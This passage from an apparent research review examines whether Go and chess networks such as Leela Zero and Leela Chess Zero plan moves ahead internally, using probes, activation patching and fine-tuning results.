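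A limited literature search in late 2026 found no probing or sparse-autoencoder study of a Go policy network from 2025 or 2026. The closest work it found was *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), which feeds KataGo's activations to a language model that learns to predict human moves. The largest version correctly predicted 50% of 5-dan amateurs' moves, compared with 39% for a version that received KataGo's top moves as text. The activations therefore contain useful information that a list of top moves leaves out. However, a language model with billions of weights can do much more computation than a linear probe, and this one predicted the current move rather than later ones.

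### Networks trained to predict several moves

Go networks can easily be trained to predict future moves. Tian and Zhu (2016), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, trained a 12-layer network on human games to predict up to three moves in parallel: the player's next move, the opponent's reply and the player's following move. Predicting two or three moves instead of one raised the network's win rate against Pachi by about 10 to 15 percentage points, but barely improved its prediction of the next move. Their best version reached 3 dan, a solid amateur rank, on the KGS server without search.

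Tian and Zhu wanted the network to focus on "a strategic plan" and to have more to learn from in each position. Their results support the second aim more clearly than the first. They measured accuracy only for the immediate move, so we don't know how well the network predicted the two later moves. The same final layers also produce all the outputs in parallel, so the predicted reply is never an input to the choice of move. Training on future moves may simply have given the shared layers better features.

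In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained a video-generating model to draw up to eight moves of a chess puzzle's solution. It found the right first move in 41.7% of puzzles, compared with 33.7% for a model trained to draw only the first move. The team then forced the drawn reply to be either the strongest answer to the model's move or a weak one. The first move changed in only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles. Learning to draw the continuation had improved the model's choice of first move, but the model didn't use the drawn continuation to make that choice.

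Finding a future move in a network trained only to choose the present one is more informative than finding it in an output trained to predict that future move. The latter shows that the network can compute the move when trained to do so, but not that it would otherwise. Direct training can make a large difference to what a network learns. When Wu trained a network directly to recognise ladders, three or four residual blocks were enough for ladders about ten points long. A network trained to predict human moves didn't learn to judge ladders even after he added a block designed for them.

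### A probe for the move two turns ahead

Researchers looking for future moves that a Go network wasn't trained to predict should choose a network without extra outputs for later moves, which rules out KataGo. They run an AlphaGo Zero-style network on a position and record its most probable move, $a_1$. They play that move, run the network again for the opponent's reply, $a_2$, and a third time for the player's next move, $a_3$. The probe must predict $a_3$ from the activations of the first pass alone. In the corner position, if the network plays D1 for Black and B1 for White, the target is A1.

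Let $h_i$ be the activations at point $i$ after some block. The probe gives each point a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(a_3 = i) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot h_i + b}}{\sum_j e^{\,w \cdot h_j + b}}$$

The sum is over the empty points other than $a_1$, and the researchers exclude positions where $a_3$ is not one of those points. (The constant $b$ cancels, so only $w$ matters.) They train one probe per block, choose the best on a validation set, and test it once on positions from other games.

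Even high accuracy may have nothing to do with look-ahead. A predictor trained on many examples of the corner shape can memorize that A1 follows D1 and B1. Many forced exchanges in Go are just as predictable. In quiet positions, $a_3$ is often the second most valuable move currently on the board, and the network may represent it as an alternative to $a_1$ rather than as a later move.

The probe therefore has to beat a predictor that sees only the board, meaning the same 17 input grids as the network. This predictor should also receive $a_1$, because a probe can often guess the continuation once it has found the network's chosen move. The researchers can also test how often $a_3$ is the policy head's second choice. The quantity of interest is

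$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{activations}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{best baseline}}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of the test positions contain forced exchanges. The board-only predictor is right in 95% of these positions and 20% of the others, or 65% overall. The probe is right in 96% and 35%, or about 72% overall. Nearly all of its gain comes from the unforced positions, where it is 15 points better, so the researchers should report the two groups separately.

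Razlighi and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a model trained to draw only the next chess move. They measured average precision, which is 100% when a probe ranks every square of the future move above all other squares.

| Future move | Chance | Board only | Board and true first move | Model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's reply | 2.7% | 32.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Player's follow-up | 2.5% | 38.0% | 41.4% | 47.1% |

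The board and the first move account for most of the 47.8% result, leaving gains of about 7 and 6 points over the baselines. Without those baselines, the result would look like strong evidence of look-ahead, since chance is 2.7%. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a probe for the move two turns ahead reached 92%, but it was compared with a randomly initialised copy of the network, which reached 15%, rather than with a trained board-only predictor.

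It is hard to decide how powerful the board-only predictor should be. A network computes its activations from the board, so they can't contain any information that the board lacks. A large enough predictor could therefore learn to look ahead by itself and reduce the gain to zero even if the network plans. A linear predictor, such as the one in the chess comparison, can't combine stones into features such as liberties or eyes, so the probe may beat it only because the network has already computed those features for the present position. For Go, a reasonable compromise is a small convolutional network with enough layers to recognise local shapes but too few to follow a long sequence. Researchers could also vary its size and see how quickly the gain disappears.

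An even harder test would use pairs of boards that have the same local stones and the same $a_1$ but differ in a distant stone that changes $a_3$. A predictor that relies only on local shapes would give the same answer for both. Ladders are a natural source of such pairs, since each move is forced but the result can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

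## How Leela Zero judges ladders

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du's study of Leela Zero, compares boards with and without a distant stone that determines whether a ladder works. Du copied activations from one board's forward pass into the other's and concluded that the network judges ladders with simple heuristics, not internal search. The evidence supports this for short ladders with a simple obstacle, but we can infer much less from it about the rest of the network's play.

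### Why ladders suit the question

In a ladder, the attacker keeps putting a string in atari and the defender keeps extending it. Suppose Black has a stone at F4 whose last liberty is F5, after White has played G4. Black extends to F5, which gives the string two liberties, F6 and G5. White takes F6, Black extends to G5, White takes H5 and Black extends to G6. The string has two liberties again, and its front has moved one point diagonally in four moves, from F5 to G6. If nothing is in the way, the ladder continues to the edge of the board, where White captures the whole string. A black stone on the path, called a ladder breaker, lets Black escape. White should avoid starting a ladder in that case, because a failed ladder leaves her with many weak stones.

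A beginner reads a ladder move by move. A ladder that crosses the whole board takes about 60 moves to read, according to *How LZ reads out ladders*, a forum thread by xela, a Go player who tested several Leela Zero networks. Facebook AI (2019), which built ELF OpenGo, says human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead. Almost every move in a simple ladder is forced, so a player can solve it by following a single line. Ladders are therefore a good test of look-ahead but a poor test of internal search, which requires comparing several lines.

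Go programs have often struggled with ladders. *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a thread that quotes the ELF team's paper, describes a test of ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder scenarios. The program still made mistakes late in training, and increasing its search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. Facebook AI thought the program probably learned ladders by brute force, one length at a time.

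KataGo avoids the problem because separate code works out ladders and gives the network the results, as Wang and colleagues explain. One of the network's inputs marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder, so KataGo's ladder judgements are weak evidence of what the network works out by itself. Leela Zero's network receives only the stones, their recent history and whose turn it is. Du used the largest Leela Zero network, which has 40 residual blocks, 256 channels and about 47 million parameters, without any search outside the network.

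### Policies from intermediate layers

Du tested whether information keeps its place as it moves through the tower. He fed the activations after each block straight to the policy head, skipping the remaining blocks. The logit lens is a similar method for language models.

The shape of the position was already recognisable after the first block, which Du calls layer 0. By layer 10, the highest-scoring points on two example boards were nearly the same as in the final output. But the readouts were still noisy, and over 50 boards from real games, the full set of move probabilities became close to the final one only after layer 30.

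Channel 166 alone resembles the final policy, and even at layer 0 it is active only at empty points. Channel 24 holds a similar map shifted down by one row, which leaves the top row free to record how good passing would be. Du also predicted from the policy head's weights that strong moves in the third row from the bottom would make passing more likely. Du tested this on four rotated or mirrored versions of a position, which are all equivalent in Go. The network gave passing two to three times as much probability in the version with strong moves in that row as in the others.

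These readouts show that the network gradually revises a guess, which both a heuristic network and one with look-ahead could do. Du also measured only how closely the intermediate policies match the final one, not how well they play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* later measured playing strength layer by layer in a chess network.

The value head first computes a weighted sum of the 256 channels at each point. The weights form a direction that researchers could try to reverse in a retargeting test, but this direction represents the likely result from the current position, not the outcome of an imagined sequence of moves.

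### Fifty pairs of boards

For the ladder experiment, Du generated the start of a ladder and made two boards from it, one with a single-stone breaker and one without. Black was always the attacker and to move. The positions of the ladder and breaker varied, and the ladder began at one of two lengths.

Over 50 pairs, the mean log probability of the move that continues the ladder was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one. These correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. Leela Zero's policy head therefore responds strongly to the breaker in a single pass.

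Du then ran the network on the board without a breaker and replaced some of the activations with those from the breaker board. The patching score is the same as in the corner example: the change in the move's log probability, divided by the whole difference between the two boards. Suppose a patch lowers the ladder move's probability from 39.7% to 10%, which has a log of −2.303. The effect is

$$\frac{-2.303 - (-0.925)}{-3.375 - (-0.925)} = \frac{-1.378}{-2.450} \approx 0.56$$

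or 56% of the difference between the two boards. The effects of separate patches needn't add up to 100%. As a reader of the study pointed out, some patches may push the other way, and Du did find late layers that made the network less confident in the ladder move when there was no breaker.

### The signal in channel 118

Patching channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9%. On a pair of boards with the average probabilities, this would lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. Channel 244 had the second-largest effect in the same layers, 15.7%, which would lower the probability only to about 27%. The patch to channel 118 replaced 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers, or one in every 256 that those layers produce.

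Du also used path patching, which copies activations along chosen routes between layers instead of everywhere at once. Layers before layer 10 had almost no direct effect on the output, so channel 118 must influence the move through later layers. That later computation is spread over many channels and remains largely unexplained.

Du also explained only part of how the network calculates its record of the breaker in channel 118. Du found 154 combinations of layer and channel, all in layers 0 to 3, that help to form this signal, but patching the routes through them had an effect of only 31.5%, about two-fifths of the effect of channel 118 itself.

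Channel 118 seems to record that a stone lies in a certain direction, whether or not a ladder is heading towards it. When Du moved one black stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the policy changed completely but the channel looked almost the same, so the channel does not detect ladders.

This result shows only that the network has recorded the breaker by layer 4. Du writes that the network forms its ladder judgement by then, but it still has to combine the record of the breaker with the presence of a ladder, and it may do so much later, since 35 blocks remain.

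The patch is evidence that the later blocks don't play out the ladder from the positions of the stones. In the patched run, the board has no breaker, and other channels still carry the positions of the actual stones. If the later blocks followed the ladder through those positions, they would find an open path and keep the ladder move's probability high. Instead, the probability drops most of the way to its value on the breaker board. The patch can't rule out that the later blocks simulate the ladder and use channel 118 to decide where it ends.

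Du looked directly for internal search and found a few channels whose activations seemed to play out the ladder across the board. Du found that these channels had no causal role in the choice of the ladder move, but does not give effect sizes for them, and patching can miss a channel's effect if another channel carries the same information.

The successful patch changes the network's record of what is on the board but not its aim, so it is not retargeting. The network then avoids the ladder because a broken ladder is bad for winning.

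### How far information travels

Each convolution moves information at most one point, including diagonally. With the opening convolution and two more per block, the activations at a point after layer $k$ can depend on stones up to

$$r(k) = 1 + 2(k+1) = 2k + 3$$

points away. This gives 3 points after layer 0, 9 after layer 3 and 11 after layer 4.

In one of Du's examples, it takes at least four blocks for the breaker to affect the activations at the ladder move, which implies that it is about eight points away. Channel 118 differs sharply between the two boards by layer 4, so the network detects the breaker almost as soon as its design allows.

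The ladder advances one point diagonally every four moves, so it takes about 32 moves to reach a breaker eight points away. By the end of layer 4, the network has applied only 11 convolutions in sequence. At one move per convolution, it would have followed the ladder for less than three points, so channel 118 can't be the result of reading the ladder at that pace. But the moves are forced and repetitive, so a network might learn to cover four of them in one step.

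### Whether a diagonal signal could count as simulation

Suppose a channel passes information along the diagonal. In Du's main case the ladder runs from the upper right to the lower left, so news of a breaker has to travel back towards the upper right. Let $x$ count columns from the left and $y$ count rows from the bottom. A simple rule for the signal $m$ after step $t+1$ is

$$m_{t+1}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the defender has a stone at } (x,y) \\ -1 & \text{if the attacker has a stone there} \\ m_t(x-1,\,y-1) & \text{if the point is empty} \end{cases}$$

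with $m_0 = 0$ everywhere. If a breaker stands eight points down the diagonal, the first step sets the signal to 1 at the breaker's own point, and eight more steps carry it to the start of the ladder. Each step copies a number from a neighbouring point, so one convolution can do roughly that much. This rule is only an illustration, since Du did not establish how channel 118 forms. A real one would also have to check neighbouring diagonals, because a breaker can stand slightly to one side.

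This is arguably a simulation, because each step covers the same stretch of the board as four forced moves, and the final signal gives the network the ladder's outcome. Many Go players take the same shortcut, following the diagonal by eye without imagining every stone.

However, the rule never represents a future move. It finds the first stone on a line through the present board, and would give the same answer if there were no ladder. Channel 118 behaves this way, since it hardly changed when Du removed the ladder. The signal alone is a heuristic under the definitions used for look-ahead, though it is useful because it summarises the result of a long forced sequence. It could become part of look-ahead if later layers used it to build a representation of the ladder's future stones and chose the move from that.

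Boards on which the diagonal rule gives the wrong answer would help to separate the two. For example, the attacker might be able to capture the breaker with a move that also keeps the ladder going. Or the defender might have no stone on the path but escape because the ladder puts one of the attacker's strings in atari. If the policy head judged such ladders correctly, and patching the represented later moves changed its choice, the case for look-ahead would be much stronger. Du's dataset used only the simplest kind of breaker.

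### Longer ladders and other networks

Du limited the dataset to two starting lengths because the network judged ladders much worse when they began shorter or longer. This fits a heuristic better than move-by-move reading. If the network read ahead from the present position, the number of ladder stones already there should have little effect on its judgment, provided the remaining path is the same. Du suggests that long ladders are rare in the training games because players almost never play them out.

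xela noticed a related pattern. Stronger networks gave a low probability to a defender's first attempt to escape from a working ladder. Once that move was on the board, though, they often rated continuing the escape as the best move. xela's explanation is that strong networks seldom start a hopeless escape in self-play, so a half-finished escape is usually a sign that the ladder is broken. A network could learn this association without reading the ladder at all.

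The same tests show how the ability changed as Leela Zero grew. xela gave seven networks a position where White should start a long ladder and another where the ladder was broken. The table gives the policy head's probability for White's ladder move, G4, before any search.

| Network | Blocks | Ladder works | Ladder is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% |
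| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% |

Only the 40-block network, network 258, distinguished the two positions. The networks with 15 and 20 blocks had enough layers for information to cross the board, but still recommended the broken ladder more strongly than the working one. Network 258 also came later in training, so its greater depth may not explain the difference.

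This pair of positions is less well controlled than Du's. Stones in three corners differ in colour or location from one position to the other, so the network could be responding to something other than the breaker. Another player in the thread suggested moving the breaker one point at a time until the ladder works, to see how sharply the policy changes. This would show whether the network judges the ladder exactly or only roughly associates ladders with stones in the opposite corner.

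A third player found a mistake by a later network, number 266. A black stone at P15 broke the ladder by standing in its path. The program answered with a nearby move that did not restore the ladder, and it used only three of its 1.3 million playouts to check Black's escape at F5. When the player played the escape, the program's estimate of White's chances fell. P15 is ten points from F5, well within the network's reach. One position isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that the program can miss a single-stone breaker when the ladder is long.

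Du's detailed results also cover only one of the four diagonal directions. The network performs about equally well in all four but uses separate mechanisms. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on this part of the project, found a similar early signal for each of the other three directions. This makes the result more general but doesn't favour heuristics over look-ahead, because a convolutional network has no built-in knowledge of rotation and would have to learn either method separately for each direction.

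Du's conclusion is convincing for what channel 118 does on these boards, and fairly convincing for how the network judges short ladders. It doesn't show that Leela Zero never looks ahead. Ladders are unusually easy to judge with a heuristic, because the outcome of a long sequence often depends on one stone on one line. A fight where each reply opens different possibilities can't be judged by checking one line, and Du did not study such positions.

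### Replies and later work

David Wu supported the heuristic account in a comment on the study. He pointed to previously discovered positions where Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group was in atari. He thinks this suggests that such networks learn "a bunch of heuristics on top of heuristics" that nearly always work, rather than a correct general method.

Wu also warned that the network may not literally count liberties. Expert players care about how many moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent must first make a protective connection. A network could learn to estimate this number from the shape of the stones, and its activations would then contain information about future play without representing the moves. Wu recommended studying eyes first, because a network only needs to count them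 up to two.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, measured ladder information in other Go networks. They trained two 10-block networks on a million human games, one with only convolutional blocks and one that also had three transformer blocks. They then froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict whether the defender in a ladder escapes. On 166,500 test ladders, this output was right 59.15% of the time with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the mixed one. Escapes and captures were equally common in the data, so always giving the same answer would score about 50%.

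Ten convolutional blocks are enough for information to cross the board, so limited reach alone does not explain the low score. We can't infer Leela Zero's accuracy from these scores because the networks learned from human games rather than self-play. The team did not intervene on the activations, so we also can't tell from the scores how either network obtains its ladder information or whether it uses that information to choose moves. In one ladder position, Ju and colleagues found that the mixed network's attention concentrated on the three threatened stones and the distant stone they could connect to. A network could produce that pattern by checking for a breaker or by reading the moves in between.

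A limited search in October 2026 found no replication of Du's patching experiment on another Go network. Later studies of this kind mostly concern chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports the opposite result, that future moves influence the network's choice.

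## Interventions on chess networks

The network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela) learns from tree search, as AlphaGo Zero's does, and is separate from the Go program Leela Zero's. Jenner and colleagues found evidence that Leela's network looks ahead, mainly by changing its activations during single forward passes. Other researchers have extended the result to longer lines and examined how the network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. Critics reply that the same experiments would succeed on a network that had only memorised patterns spanning several moves.

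### Leela's network and its strength in one pass

Jenner and colleagues studied a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Every layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For each pair of squares, a head computes an attention weight that sets how much one square receives from the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these weights and the whole network has about 1.5 million. The policy head scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). Jenner's team therefore guessed that the network also stores future moves on the squares those moves involve.

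A bot that used only the policy head of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess server Lichess. Such ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *Beyond Search-Imitation* reports that another chess network, which uses almost no search, was rated 2895 against people on Lichess but 2299 in a tournament of programs. In program tournaments, the network that Jenner's team studied was rated about 2268, and BT4, a newer Leela network, about 2374. Nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls, so "master strength" is a safer description than "grandmaster strength".

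### Selecting positions with a weaker network

Human players judge many positions without calculating, and a network might do the same. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for positions where simple heuristics were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a listed best continuation. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

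They then compared Leela with Little Demon 2, a convolutional chess network with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the first player's moves a probability of at most 10%, while Leela gave each at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one obvious continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. Jenner writes in his post about the work that the mechanisms the team found seem "much less prevalent in random states", so the results describe sharp tactical positions rather than typical play.

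The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there.

The team used the weak network again to choose the second board for activation patching. For each puzzle they generated a few hundred variants by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept variants that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly changed the weak network's output. Patching between a puzzle and such a variant isolates information that Leela uses and the weak network does not. That information need not involve future moves, because Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and may just have learned more patterns.

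### A knight sacrifice on g6

In one of the puzzles, Black's king is on h8 behind a pawn on h7, and White has a rook on d4. White checks with a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the file in front of the king. White then moves the rook to h4, the target square of the third move, for checkmate. The altered board differs at h6, which lies between h4 and the king.

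Jenner and colleagues copied activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. In an early layer, copying h6 had the largest effect on the knight move, as expected, since the two inputs differ only there. In a middle layer, the largest effect came from h4, and in a late layer it came from g6, where the policy head reads the score of the knight move. So information about the change at h6 seems to pass through h4 before it affects the choice of g6.

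The averages over all the puzzles follow the same order. The team measured log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for the correct move. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These effects averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 37%.

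The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it landed on a square of its own. The team suggests that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. Either could be true, but if the network plays out the line step by step, the experiment found evidence only of the player's moves.

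The effects also vary widely between puzzles. In an interview, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that some puzzles show no effect even after the filtering. He said his team had looked at a number of these and thought they could explain why, but that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers.

### Attention head L12H12

When the team patched attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had a much larger average effect than any other. It often carries information from the target square of the third move to that of the first (from h4 to g6 in the example). In 29.8% of the puzzles, the attention weight for that route was the largest of the head's 4,096.

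The team then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. But in puzzles where the first and second moves land on different squares, the other weights mattered more than this one. The head may therefore have a role specific to sacrifices and do something else in other positions.

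Other heads seem to represent what a piece could do after a future move. Of the 360 heads, the team identified 22 whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 for the bishop and 29 for the rook. They blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that would land there. In the g6 example, they blocked information from leaving h4 through the rook heads, except towards d4, where the rook comes from. The network can then still represent the rook's move to h4, but not what the rook attacks from there.

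In 60% of puzzles with continuations longer than three moves, this block lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is better evidence of look-ahead than patching single squares, because the piece has not yet reached the square it would attack from. If the attacks of a rook on h4 affect the choice of the knight move, the network is using information about a position that has not yet occurred.

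### The probe for the third move

The probe that finds the third move with 92% accuracy copies the way an attention head compares two squares. Let $h_y$ be the activations at square $y$ and $h_{t_1}$ those at the target of the first move. The probability that the third move lands on $y$ is

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \frac{e^{(U h_y)\cdot(V h_{t_1})}}{\sum_{y'} e^{(U h_{y'})\cdot(V h_{t_1})}}$$

where $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices that each reduce 768 numbers to 32. The team trained one probe per layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose through the network and peaked after layer 12. A second probe of the same form finds the square that the piece comes from.

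Such probes reached 15% accuracy on an untrained copy of Leela, so they can't solve the puzzles by themselves, but the team had no board-only baseline. The team had also selected puzzles with one clear continuation that Leela would find, which favours high accuracy.

The probe has not passed the causal test in Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of planning. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harms Leela's play, but that random changes can do as much damage. He had no result where adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a different, predicted move. The causal evidence comes from the patching and attention experiments, which show that certain squares and routes matter, but connecting these results to future moves requires interpretation.

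### Lines of up to seven moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied these methods to the same network and tested later moves, up to the seventh, which is the player's fourth after three replies by the opponent. On 2,200 puzzles of that length, probe accuracy fell with each later move. For the seventh move it was low, but still above that of a probe on an untrained network.

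Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares on which the moves land. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third on another, as in the g6 sacrifice. In a 123 puzzle all three squares differ. The network behaves differently across these sets:

| Type of puzzle | Result |
|---|---|
| 112 | L12H12 has the largest effect of any head |
| 111 | Two heads in layer 11 matter more |
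| 122 and 123 | No single head has a strong effect |
| 11223 | Patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect |
| 11234 | Patching the fifth move's square has a moderate effect |
| 11233 | Patching the fifth move's square has almost no effect |

Some heads also respond differently depending on whether the line soon ends in checkmate. L12H12, however, matters for third, fifth and seventh moves, and Cruz takes this as a sign that the network reuses one mechanism at several depths. A general look-ahead procedure should work for any arrangement of squares, so the strong dependence on puzzle type suggests something more specialised. But a head that matters at all three depths is more general than a memorised rule for one combination.

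### Evidence of several lines

To search internally, a network would also need to represent alternative lines and compare them. Cruz looked for these alternatives using 609 puzzles with two good sequences each. Corrupting the squares that matter for one sequence often led the network to choose the first move of the other. A network that represents both lines would do this, but so would one that had learned two unrelated patterns, each with its own conditions, when a condition for one pattern fails.

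Jenner described to Filan an informal, unpublished test that comes closer to a comparison. In a few positions, either of two first moves began a mating sequence. When the team intervened on one move, the value head still rated the position as winning. When they intervened on both, the estimate dropped by more than the two separate effects combined. The network's evaluation therefore seemed to depend on at least one of the moves working. The team had no easy way to collect many such positions and did not turn this into a proper experiment.

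Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined how BT4 handles competing moves. They replaced its attention and feed-forward computations with simpler approximations made of features, each active on only a few squares. For each of the network's two most probable moves, they found the 100 features that most affected that move's probability. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average (about 13 shared features), compared with 0.17% for randomly chosen sets. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average and those for the rival move by 1.8%.

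Leela therefore seems to compute the scores of different moves largely in parallel. Whether this is search depends on what the separate computations contain. A collection of heuristics could also score each move by its own features, and many of the features Lin and colleagues name describe current attacks and defences, such as the squares that an enemy rook guards. One move's features also have little influence on the other's, so there is little sign that the network compares the moves internally. The only comparison may happen when the policy head converts the finished scores into probabilities. Lin and colleagues do report a puzzle in which their method shows look-ahead like that found by Jenner's team, along with more of the surrounding computation.

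### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek read out a move after every layer of the network that Jenner's team had studied, much as Du did with Leela Zero. In a tournament between these intermediate policies, strength rose from 351 at the input to 1082 after layer 10, 1356 after layer 12 and 1670 after layer 13. The full network scored 2268. Strength begins to rise steeply around the layer where L12H12 moves information to the square of the first move, though many other components change in those layers too.

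On some puzzles, Leela has the right answer at an intermediate layer but outputs the wrong one. The team calls these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, using filters like those Jenner's team used. The team also required Leela to find the player's later moves once the correct earlier moves had been played.

An early layer can find a sacrifice by accident, because the early policies favour captures and checks regardless of what follows. Sandmann's team therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The target square of the third move again had an unusually large effect. In 61.6% of the puzzles, the single weight in L12H12 had a larger effect than the head's other 4,095 weights combined. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than on solved puzzles, but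 the correct move also had a lower probability to begin with, which left less room for it to fall.

In 68.3% of these puzzles, the network replaces the solution with a quiet move, one that is neither a check nor a capture. Of the solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice. In 63.4% of cases, the network still ranks the correct move first after the last attention step, and the final feed-forward step then changes the choice. That step processes each square separately and can't bring in information from elsewhere on the board, so it probably reweights what the network has already computed instead of calculating a better line.

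To test whether a preference for safety causes the change, the team found directions in the activations that alter how much the network's moves favour concepts such as king safety. Pushing the activations after layer 13 towards giving the opponent's threats less weight recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It also raised the share solved in a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. But with the same push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Part of the benefit must therefore come from bolder play on puzzles that reward it, rather than from recovering solutions the network had already found.

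The training objective doesn't explain the quiet moves. When the team ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so training on these positions would have favoured the solution. Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in BT4, which gave a queen move that mates in one a probability of only 28.8%, lower than that of another check. Removing White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the mate, raised the probability to 91.7%. Removing only the network's feature that detects this pawn had nearly the same effect.

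These overrides are another reason not to treat KataGo's blunders as proof that it lacks look-ahead, although nobody has shown that KataGo's intermediate layers find the moves it misses.

### Fine-tuning on game outcomes

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski conjecture in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (August 2026) that if the last layers suppress good moves, further training on the results of games might bring them back. They fine-tuned BT4 on games it played against itself, choosing every move in a single pass. It learned from wins, draws and losses, partly through the value head's estimates, and was no longer trained to imitate a search.

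Such training can make a network settle on a few favourite moves too early. To prevent this, the team added a penalty to the loss,

$$\sum_a p_{\text{base}}(a)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(a)}{p(a)}$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ is the original network's probability for a move and $p$ the new one. If a move drops from 0.3 to 0.003, its term is $0.3 \times \ln 100 \approx 1.4$, so abandoning a move that the original network considered promising is expensive.

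The team tested the network on forced mates from Lichess. The number in "mate in 3" counts only the winner's moves. A puzzle counts as solved if the network's top-ranked move preserves the forced mate at every turn. The table also gives the geometric mean probability of playing the whole solution when moves are sampled from the policy head's output.

| Mate in | Solved by the original | Solution probability, original | After training with the penalty | After training without it |
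|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.915 | 0.954 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.819 | 0.894 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 92.6% | 0.615 | 0.712 | 0.492 |
| 4 | 77.2% | 0.344 | 0.411 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 58.0% | 0.161 | 0.169 | 0.011 |

With the penalty, the network solved about 81% of mates in 4, up from 77.2%. Short mates had almost no room to improve, and the gains in accuracy came from mates in 3 or more.

Longer mates give the network more chances to go wrong, so some decline with depth is inevitable. A rough correction is to assume that the position after the first move of a mate in 5 is about as hard as an average mate in 4. On that assumption, the original network finds the first move in 58.0/77.2, or 75%, of mates in 5. The same calculation gives 83% for mates in 4, 94% for mates in 3 and 99% for mates in 2, so first moves do get harder to find as the mate gets longer. A network with limited look-ahead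 would show this pattern, but so would one that only matches patterns, because longer combinations are rarer in the training games.

Fine-tuning mostly corrected near misses. In a suite of 100,000 puzzles, the original network chose a wrong move at 6,840 positions, and the fine-tuned one corrected 1,595 of them. It corrected about 41% of those where the original had given the solution a probability above 30%, and none of the 390 where that probability was below 5%. This is consistent with the original network having found the moves but ranked them too low. The results give no sign that the network learned to look further ahead, and the puzzle scores can't show whether fine-tuning undid the override that Sandmann's team found.

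Solving more puzzles also did not guarantee stronger play in whole games. The best versions gained about 17 Elo points over the original. A control version, trained directly on puzzle solutions, solved 96.8% of the 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, but lost 258 Elo points. Mechanisms that researchers find in puzzles may therefore explain only a small part of the network's playing strength.

### The multi-move pattern objection

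The forum user p.b. accepts the measurements that Jenner's team reported but not the conclusion. In a comment on Jenner's post, p.b. argues that Leela may recognise patterns that span several moves. For example, it could learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 is promising when the black king is on h8, another white piece covers g8 and a white rook can reach the h-file. Further training could add exceptions for positions where a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook, or where a black knight on g2 guards h4.

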